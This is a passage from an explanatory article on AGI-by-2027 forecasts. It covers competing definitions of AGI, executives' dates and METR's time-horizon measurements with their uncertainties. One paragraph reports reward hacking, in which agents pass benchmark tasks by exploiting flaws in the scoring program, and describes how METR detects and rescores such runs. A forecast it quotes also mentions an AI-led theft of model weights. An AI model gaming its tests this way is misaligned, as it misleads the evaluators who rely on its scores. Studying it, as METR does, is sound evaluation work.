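# Are forecasts of artificial general intelligence by 2027 credible?

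## What a forecast of AGI by 2027 claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Some forecasters and heads of AI companies expect it in 2027 or soon after, largely because AI systems can now complete much longer tasks in programming, mathematics and research than they could a year or two ago. Sceptics reply that these successes come mostly from tasks that are clearly specified and quick to check, and that a lot of real work is neither. The two sides also often define AGI differently, which explains part of their disagreement over dates.

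The dispute sharpened in November 2026, when METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a report on Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The report concluded that Anthropic's pace of development had roughly doubled, mostly because the company's own AI was helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected the reactions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". He meant runaway recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which speeds it up further. In the same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter real research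 tasks than the popular trend lines imply. The AI critic Gary Marcus had already ruled out AGI in 2026 and 2027 in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*. He doubted that many people would publicly disagree, though several had by November.

Both sides are arguing about the abilities of models and, increasingly, of agents. A model is the trained program at the core of a system such as Claude or ChatGPT. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

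The year in a headline can be a forecast's mode, the single most likely year, or its median, the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the rest over later decades. The mode is 2027, even though this person sees an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive that year. The median is 2030, because the chances through 2030 add up to 53%. Something similar happened with *AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns* describes 2027 as the project's most likely year for AI to automate coding, and quotes Kokotajlo's later remark that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published".

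Forecasts of AGI by 2027 usually come with qualifications too. The AI Futures Project's newest forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, according to a passage quoted on thezvi, the newsletter of the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. If companies or governments held development back, AGI would arrive later, but that wouldn't mean the forecast's reasoning was bad. AGI can also count as having arrived when it exists only inside a company. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports that METR saw test scores for three internal Anthropic models that were better than any the public had seen. A forecast for 2027 could therefore come true some time before outsiders could check it.

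### What counts as AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a recurring survey of experts and practised forecasters called LEAP. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?", Jason Lee, 2026) paraphrases the survey's unusually specific definition of AGI, which requires an AI to surpass a top-10% professional in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Because of the cost limit, a system that argued cases as well as a leading barrister but cost ten times as much would not qualify. The experts' median forecast is 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century.

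Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, would require AGI to match the best that any human has done. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, reproduces a transcript of a January 2026 interview at Davos in which Hassabis required a system to exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can". It would have to do more than solve an equation. It would have to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art, and be able to do so across every domain. He also required the physical intelligence of elite athletes, and said robotics was still a long way from that. The Free Press Journal (2026) describes a test he has proposed, which is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Someone would have to build a model for this test, because the training text of ordinary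 commercial models is full of material on relativity.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, uses a scale instead of a single threshold. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* summarises an interview with Hannah Fry in which he defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Artificial superintelligence lies beyond that. Under Legg's proposed test for AGI, a system must first pass a comprehensive suite of typical human tasks. Teams of people then get months, with full access to every detail of the system, to look for something it cannot do, and it qualifies only if they find nothing. Because that search takes months, a system built in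 late 2027 would be unlikely to qualify before 2028.

The AI Futures Project splits the road into milestones according to whose work the AI could take over:

- The automated coder comes first. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without AI for coding. This is a forced choice between two losses, so the milestone could pass while human engineers still had plenty of useful work to do.
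- The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can take over all of AI research. That includes what researchers call taste, the judgement about which ideas and experiments deserve the effort.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is, in the words of AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks".

When the group writes "AGI" in its tables it means TED-AI. Mowshowitz, describing the same milestones, calls both SAR and TED-AI superintelligence.

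Suppose that in December 2027 a company has an agent that does the desk work of an average employee competently in any field, costs eight times as much as the employee, and has never had an original idea. Legg could call it minimal AGI if his teams of testers found no gap. It would fail the LEAP definition on both skill and cost, it would fall far short of TED-AI, and Hassabis would presumably say it was nowhere near AGI. Whether a forecast of "AGI in 2027" was right would therefore depend on which of these definitions was used.

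The wording of a question can change a forecast even when both versions should give about the same date. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every human task by 2047, but the date for a 50% chance that they could do every occupation was 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, yet it was 69 years later. Perhaps the word "occupation" made respondents think of parts of a job beyond its separate tasks, or perhaps few people have views firm enough to give the same answer when the phrasing changes. Under the task wording, the combined forecast already gave a 10% chance by 2027. The survey predates most of the progress that drives the current argument, so its dates are poor evidence about 2027, but it still shows how much a definition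 can move a date.

Some people have concluded that the term "AGI" is no longer useful. Henry Papadatos, who directs the French organisation SaferAI, argued that it made sense when AI systems only played chess or Go, but means less now that they are fairly general. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* relays his remarks from the Guardian. He has a point, but people still forecast when AGI will arrive, and those forecasts need interpreting.

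### What company leaders and commentators now forecast

Hassabis has changed his forecast the most. At Davos in January 2026 he put AGI five to ten years away, which means 2031 to 2036. In the spring he told an audience at Stanford that it might arrive in 2030, plus or minus a year. Marcus quoted the two statements side by side to mock them. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in October he told WSJ Magazine it was two to three years off, which means 2028 or 2029. His earliest date moved up by about three years within ten months, while his definition of AGI, as far as the reports show, remained the full range of human cognition. He cites progress in agents. He has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to get governments, economists and the public to take the subject seriously, which is a reason to treat his dates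 as partly advocacy.

Legg's forecast has barely changed. In December 2025 he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and in September 2026 he told the Financial Times that he was still comfortable with that figure, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He also thought recent claims by executives at Nvidia and OpenAI that AGI had been achieved were premature. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so around 2031 to 2034. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean something closer to full AGI, and he now expects it around 2028. The two founders' forecasts are therefore several years apart, although both men cite 2028.

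Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given dates for at least three different targets. The most ambitious is "powerful AI", which his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the statement, calls it the only official AGI timeline from an AI company that its author knows of, and explains why the author thinks it unlikely to come true. At Davos in January 2025, according to a secondhand report in The Free Press Journal, Amodei spoke of AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that he made a narrower claim at Davos in January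 2026, that the industry was six to twelve months from AI handling most software engineering from end to end. That window closes in January 2027, and such a system would be close to an automated coder and well short of AGI.

The view of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is harder to put in a table. According to the journalist who interviewed Hassabis at Davos, and who had spoken to Altman a few weeks before, Altman thinks AGI is underdefined and wishes everyone could agree that it had already passed and turn to superintelligence. Hassabis replied that AGI should not become a marketing term.

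The *State of AI Report* is an annual survey of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich. Its 2026 edition, published on 8 October, made nine predictions for the following twelve months, and the last reads in full "AGI 2027" (State of AI, 2026). The other eight describe events, such as an AI-led cyberattack stealing the complete weights of a leading lab's closed model. Lee points out that a prediction without a definition cannot be graded a year later, since one person will be able to insist that AGI has arrived and another that it is far away. He also defends Benaich, arguing that a strict definition pushes the date back and a loose one means AGI has already arrived, so leaving the term undefined may be the honest choice. That may be so, but the prediction still cannot be tested.

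| Who | When stated | Milestone | Date and probability | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | December 2025, repeated September 2026 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 | Interview with Hannah Fry, via The Decoder; Financial Times, via CNA |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI as the full range of human cognition | 2028 or 2029, no probability | WSJ Magazine, via Tom's Guide |
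| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027, no probability | Anthropic's submission to the White House, quoted by Redwood Research |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | Most software engineering, end to end | July 2026 to January 2027, no probability | Davos, via Observer |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Late 2025 | None; calls AGI underdefined | None | Relayed by an interviewer, in Marcus |
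| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027, no probability | Its own list, State of AI |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR; TED-AI | SAR likely in 2027; TED-AI 35–65% before 2028 | The group's update, quoted on thezvi |
| Gary Marcus | Spring 2026 | AGI as Hassabis defined it in January | Not this decade | His own post, Marcus |

Only Legg and the AI Futures Project give a probability for some form of AGI. Readers can't tell whether the other speakers mean their dates as a mode, a median or a hope. Among the company leaders, only Amodei has named early 2027 for anything like AGI, and he did so in a document that is now 21 months old.

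### The argument for 2027

The case for so early a date rests on a mechanism. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, gives it in a few lines. Agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, progress passes the human level around the middle of the year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. (The subtitle hedges: "Or maybe 2028".) With the unstated parts filled in, the argument has four premises:

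1. The length of task that AI completes in tests grows exponentially, and goes on doing so through 2027.
2. What AI can do in tests carries over to real work.
3. Once AI does much of the work of AI research, AI progress speeds up.
4. The faster progress supplies the versatility and reliability that AI still lacks.

Exponential growth has the most data behind it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Lee reports that in April 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, which would make it six to eight times as long after a year. It is uncertain whether the trend will hold for another year. Mowshowitz, who thinks rapid progress in 2027 is a realistic prospect, warns that with an exponential, even a small change in the rate of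 acceleration can move the date a great deal.

Naam challenges the inference from test results to real work. A benchmark needs tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, which favours tidy problems over the messy ones common in real jobs. He reports that from June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He says he uses little if any data from Anthropic, which has not released comparably detailed figures. The best sceptical evidence therefore comes from OpenAI and Google, and the most alarming from Anthropic, and both may be accurate.

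The METR report is the main evidence for the claim that AI speeds up AI research. Its best guess is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. The comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted much of the supporting evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. The estimate also relies on test scores, so anyone who doubts that scores carry over to real work has reason to doubt it too.

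If the pace of AI progress has doubled by December 2026, a milestone that would have been four years away at the old pace will arrive at the end of 2028. A milestone will arrive in 2027 only if it was already close or if the speed-up keeps growing as the AI that causes it improves. The AI Futures Project expects the speed-up to keep growing. Mowshowitz puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

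In April 2026, Hassabis listed several abilities that AI still lacks, including learning continuously from new experience, retaining information over long tasks, and reasoning without elementary mistakes. Forecasters who expect AGI in 2027 mostly expect automated researchers to develop these abilities quickly, and do not claim that anyone has done so already. In Mowshowitz's account, whoever has an SAR uses it to build better AI and soon has TED-AI. Members of the AI Futures Project are less sure of this step. They think SAR is likely in 2027 but put the probability of TED-AI before 2028 at no more than 65%. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) expects many of today's weaknesses to be "learned away" as models and the software around them improve together, though he concedes that sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement has not yet been demonstrated. A related prediction in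 the report is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, with no upgrade to the model, but Lee expects this to be hard to grade because every company measures failure in its own way.

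## How the length of tasks that AI can complete is measured

The evidence that AI can complete longer and longer tasks comes mostly from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method, and METR has since expanded the set of tasks twice. METR usually gives a model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, so a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed at about half of the tasks in METR's collection that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes them much faster.

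### From test runs to a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original suite, TH1, had 170 tasks. The shortest, such as saying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster. A program scores every task, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work.

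METR then times people on the tasks. It hires professionals who average about five years of relevant experience, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. The original study used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR treats it as a two-hour task. If nobody tried or completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

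Each model then attempts each task about eight times, working as an agent with tools. METR counts every attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks scored on a scale, the pass mark is roughly the score a person reached.

The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task, *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is σ(0), which is 50%. Because the logarithms are to base 2, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by *e* to the power β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains* (2025) gives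 the average β as roughly 0.6, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the observed results most likely. Many tasks are variants of one another, and METR gives each of these less weight so that a large family of similar tasks doesn't dominate.

Suppose a model tries four unrelated tasks eight times each:

| Human time | Passes out of 8 | Chance of success on the fitted curve |
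|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7 | 87% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 65% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 35% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 13% |

In the best fit, β is about 0.62 and the horizon *h*, where the curve crosses 50%, is two hours. None of the four tasks takes two hours, so this estimate depends on results from much shorter and much longer tasks. The same curve crosses 80% at about 26 minutes.

### The series from GPT-4 to 2026

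In January 2026 METR released a larger suite, TH1.1, with 228 tasks, and used it to re-estimate the horizons of 14 models it had measured on TH1. In March it corrected an error in its curve fitting. The table lists the three sets of results separately. All values are 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Released | TH1 | TH1.1, January 2026 | TH1.1, after the March 2026 correction |
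|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | | 719 (about 300–3,960) |

GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes and Opus 4.6's was about twelve hours. That is roughly a 200-fold increase in 35 months, or one doubling every four and a half months. METR gets its own doubling times by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using all the models that were the best of their time. The answer depends on where the line starts:

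| Models released since | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, with TH1 values for the oldest models |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Progress seems to have sped up, since on both suites the doubling time is shorter when measured from a later starting date. But the shortest period contains the fewest models, and METR published no interval for it. The change of suite also cut the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, because older models did worse on TH1.1 than before and newer ones did better. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, so values from different suites shouldn't be combined into one trend.

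In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more. On the same day it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, which had become too easy for the best models.

METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Some abilities are still improving exponentially on verifiable tasks, where a program can check the answer, but models did much worse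 on tasks that call for judgement. The summary gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months, which matches the TH1.1 trend since 2023, but the original paper found about seven months. The update supports the claim that exponential growth continued through most of 2026. However, METR can only estimate how long people would take on many of its longest tasks, and the new suite adds even longer ones.

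### How uncertain the horizons are

To locate a horizon precisely, METR needs tasks that the model mostly passes and tasks that it mostly fails, but it has very few tasks that the best models mostly fail. TH1.1 contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people successfully on only five of them. Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this leaves Opus 4.6 with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Its horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier, but the interval is so wide that the apparent leap could be partly chance. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she doesn't take the twelve-hour figure literally.

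The error METR corrected in March came from a penalty in the fitting procedure that favoured small values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. A curve that is too flat tends to make the 50% horizon too long for a strong model and too short for a weak one. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. The error had also slightly exaggerated the growth in horizons, and the doubling times in the table above predate the correction.

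After that discovery METR checked how much its other choices mattered. It paid particular attention to Opus 4.6, because the model was so close to the limit of the suite:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as passed | about 9 h |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 h 11 min |
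| Adjust for errors and leave out public tasks | 5 h 20 min |

The 9-hour result looks paradoxical, because crediting the model with more successes lowers its horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks. Under the standard curve, such failures are almost impossible for a strong model, so fitting them requires a flatter curve, which reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter length. METR also tried about ten other kinds of curve, and the reasonable ones gave 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

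A model may have seen the answers to public tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the machine-learning problems that made most of the difference. METR suspects that the model is simply very good at that type of problem. Even if that is right, a handful of tasks accounted for 40% of the model's time horizon.

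The human times are imprecise. METR thinks that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. With errors that large, the tasks that appear longest tend to be ones whose recorded times are too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's adjustment for this lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third, though METR is very unsure of the size of the effect.

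Another error works in the opposite direction and may make the recorded times too short. METR's average leaves out people who failed, many of whom would presumably have needed more time than those who succeeded. In the original study, only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data at the end of November and found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between testers would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

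The doubling time was much more stable in that reanalysis, changing by less than 10% in every variation. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate changes only if the error differs between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler points out that stronger testers may have done the harder tasks, which METR's published data cannot rule out. In that case, the long tasks would have taken ordinary testers longer than METR recorded, and true growth would be faster than measured. But the longest tasks tend to have inflated times, which would make true growth slower.

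The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems from open-source projects, they again found exponential growth, but with a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on their own tasks. They suspected the time estimates supplied with SWE-bench were too low for its easier problems, which would make progress look faster than it was.

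An agent can sometimes pass a task without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for suspicious runs automatically and by hand, and human reviewers decide whether to change their scores. Because there are few long tasks, these decisions can change the measured horizon a lot. In the made-up example above, the model passed 16 of its 32 attempts. If the pass on the 16-hour task and two of the passes on the four-hour task were cheating, and METR counted them as failures, the horizon would fall from two hours to about 70 minutes. Someone who thought that cheating showed skill, or that the model could have solved the task honestly if told to, might prefer a different rule, which would give a higher figure for the same runs.

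### Objections to the measure itself

Some critics think the problem is more basic than noise. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He considers the tasks unrealistic. Because a program must be able to score them, they leave little room for value judgements. They involve no other people or agents to work with or compete against, and few require careful use of a limited resource or punish mistakes. He also objects that METR's human times come from a very small and biased sample of its peers.

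METR had listed the differences from real work in its own paper, as Witkin acknowledges, and had tried to find out how much they matter. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as novelty, limited resources and surroundings that change while the agent works. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at about the same rate on both, with no sign that progress on the messy ones had levelled off. This is decent evidence against the suggestion that all the progress is on tidy problems. It can't settle how well AI does real work, because even the messiest tasks in the suite had to be scorable by a program.

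Witkin's point about the testers is fair for the long tasks, where METR often had no recorded time from a tester who had succeeded. It is a weaker objection to the growth rate, because testers who were unusually fast or slow at everything would raise or lower all the time horizons together.

Another criticism is that human time is the wrong way to measure difficulty for a machine. *The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 essay in Gary Marcus's newsletter, praised the care METR had put into its tasks and technical report, but called the premise flawed and said that METR's publicity went far beyond what the study supported. One task, writing code that matches payments across time zones and currencies, took human experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. People might need that long because the problem is conceptually hard, or because there are 3,000 words of specification to read and dozens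 of special cases to type out. An AI might find one of these kinds of difficulty much easier than the other.

METR agrees that human time is a very imperfect proxy, but in the original study its logarithm explained about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. It is much worse at predicting whether a single model will succeed on a single task. METR found that when GPT-5 attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon on TH1, it always passed about a third of them, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% chance of success at tasks of a given length is mostly an average over tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't.

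Critics also question the shape of the curve. *How to game the METR plot* objects that results rested on just 14 samples, and gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example of a poor fit. The model passed nearly 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, so its 50% horizon ought to be longer than an hour. METR's estimate was 59 minutes because the model failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. METR later compared how well different curves predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fitting. The best was a version of its usual curve with the same steepness for every model. The general shape therefore seems reasonable, even though it can fit an individual model badly.

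*General capability* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, require such a scale. Going from a one-hour horizon to two hours might take a much larger or smaller improvement in a model than going from eight hours to sixteen, though both are one doubling. The horizons could therefore grow exactly as METR reports and still give a misleading picture of how fast the underlying ability is growing.

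### What a horizon of N hours does not mean

METR warns on its chart that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can replace an employee for a day. Its testers start each task without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would, whereas an experienced employee already knows the code, the colleagues and what went wrong last time. METR once gave some of its real programming issues to both contractors and the software's maintainers, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. At those ratios, a contractor's two-hour task would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. Naam similarly argues that specialists can be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses.

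METR wants each task to be one connected piece of work, such as debugging a complicated system in which every fix exposes a new fault, so the hours from separate tasks can't be added together. If an AI solves a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, that is little evidence that it could handle a six-month project. A horizon measured in software also can't be applied to other fields. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

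Employees also have to find out what a customer wants, or notice that they were given the wrong task, and METR's well-specified tasks hardly test this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides an early comparison with real work. It estimates that in October, agents inside the company completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

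## How a trend in task length becomes an arrival date

To get a date from METR's chart, a forecaster has to choose a target, meaning the time horizon at which AI could do the job in question. If growth stays exponential, the rest is arithmetic:

$$\text{months to wait} = D \times \log_2\frac{H_{\text{target}}}{H_{\text{now}}}$$

*D* is the doubling time in months, and the logarithm counts the doublings between today's horizon and the target. A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month and 2,000 hours a year. In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. Getting from 16 hours to a work-month takes 3.4 doublings, or about 12 months with a doubling time of 3.6 months and 24 with a doubling time of seven. Getting to a work-year takes 7 doublings, or about 25 months at the faster rate and 49 at the slower one.

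METR's newest value is higher. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. According to that account, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and this task length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The table below assumes a 40-hour work week and counts from September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra.

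| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months (April 2027) | 14 months (November 2027) |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months (May 2028) | 40 months (December 2029) |

At either speed, the trend reaches tasks of one work-month in 2027 and tasks of one work-year later. METR's chart doesn't show which of these milestones, if either, would amount to AGI.

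### How sensitive the date is

An error in the current horizon has a limited effect on the arrival date. If METR's value is twice as high as it should be, every date slips by one doubling time, or 3.6 months. Even the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans only 3.7 doublings, or about 13 months. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion, so it shifts the date more when the target is further away.

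The arrival date also depends on the success rate a forecaster requires. On METR's average curve, a model's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore delays the date by 2.3 doublings, which is 8 months at the faster pace and 16 at the slower one. This assumes that the two horizons grow at the same rate, and recently they may not have. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, noticed that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon lay roughly on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, while its 50% horizon had jumped ahead. One took this as evidence that noise had inflated the 50% figure.

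The essay's author expected the doubling time to return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, but they could not keep doing so at the same rate once it took up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. According to METR's figures, this slowdown had not happened by November 2026. Companies also make progress by buying more chips, and the author estimates that continuing to scale after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, it could take many more years.

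The target is less certain than either measured number. The same author guessed that models might have six-month horizons by early 2028, and that this would probably be enough to double the pace of research inside AI companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that the company's pace had already doubled by late 2026, when the best public models had horizons of about a week. Six working months are 1,000 hours, or 25 times as long. Anthropic's internal models were ahead of the public ones, but they would have had to be well over a year ahead to explain the gap. Either AI speeds up research at much shorter horizons than the author assumed, or METR's estimate of the speed-up is too high.

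Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) raised two doubts about a forecast of this kind. It said that AI was unlikely to reach an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028, and that even if it did, it was unlikely to get from there to automating all of AI research in the time required. The first doubt looks weaker now. If Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, its 80% horizon on the average curve is about 8 hours, and at 3.6 months per doubling the best models would reach a work-month around the end of 2027. But a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update started from the trend line up to Opus 4.6, used a doubling time of 125 days, and got February 2029 for the same milestone. Neither calculation shows whether an AI that usually succeeds at a month of programming could also run a research programme.

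### The model behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose agents gradually take over its research. A supplement modelled when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", a forerunner of the automated coder, using two methods. One extended the trend in time horizons to a required length. The other estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a benchmark of research engineering tasks, and then added time for everything the benchmark left out.

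Those additions, which the supplement called gaps, included working in very large bodies of code, coping without quick feedback, and becoming fast and cheap enough to replace engineers. Adding them is a sensible way to account for the difference between a test and a job. However, nobody had a trend line for most of the gaps, so the forecasters estimated their lengths by judgement. The longer the gaps are compared with the time needed to reach the benchmark, the less the benchmark data affect the forecast date.

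The required horizon is also a matter of judgement. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project cut the 80% horizon it required for an automated coder from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that change alone brings the date forward by almost six months. In August, the group wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or even whether any finite horizon does.

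If an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of one work year, or 2,000 hours, METR's newest value of 8 hours has to double 8 times. With steady exponential growth, that takes 29 months, which puts the automated coder in early 2029. A forecaster who predicts one in 2027 has to assume a lower target or faster growth, or use a different kind of evidence.

The supplement gave substantial weight to faster growth. In its faster-than-exponential version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then

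$$D\,\frac{1-0.9^{\,n}}{1-0.9}$$

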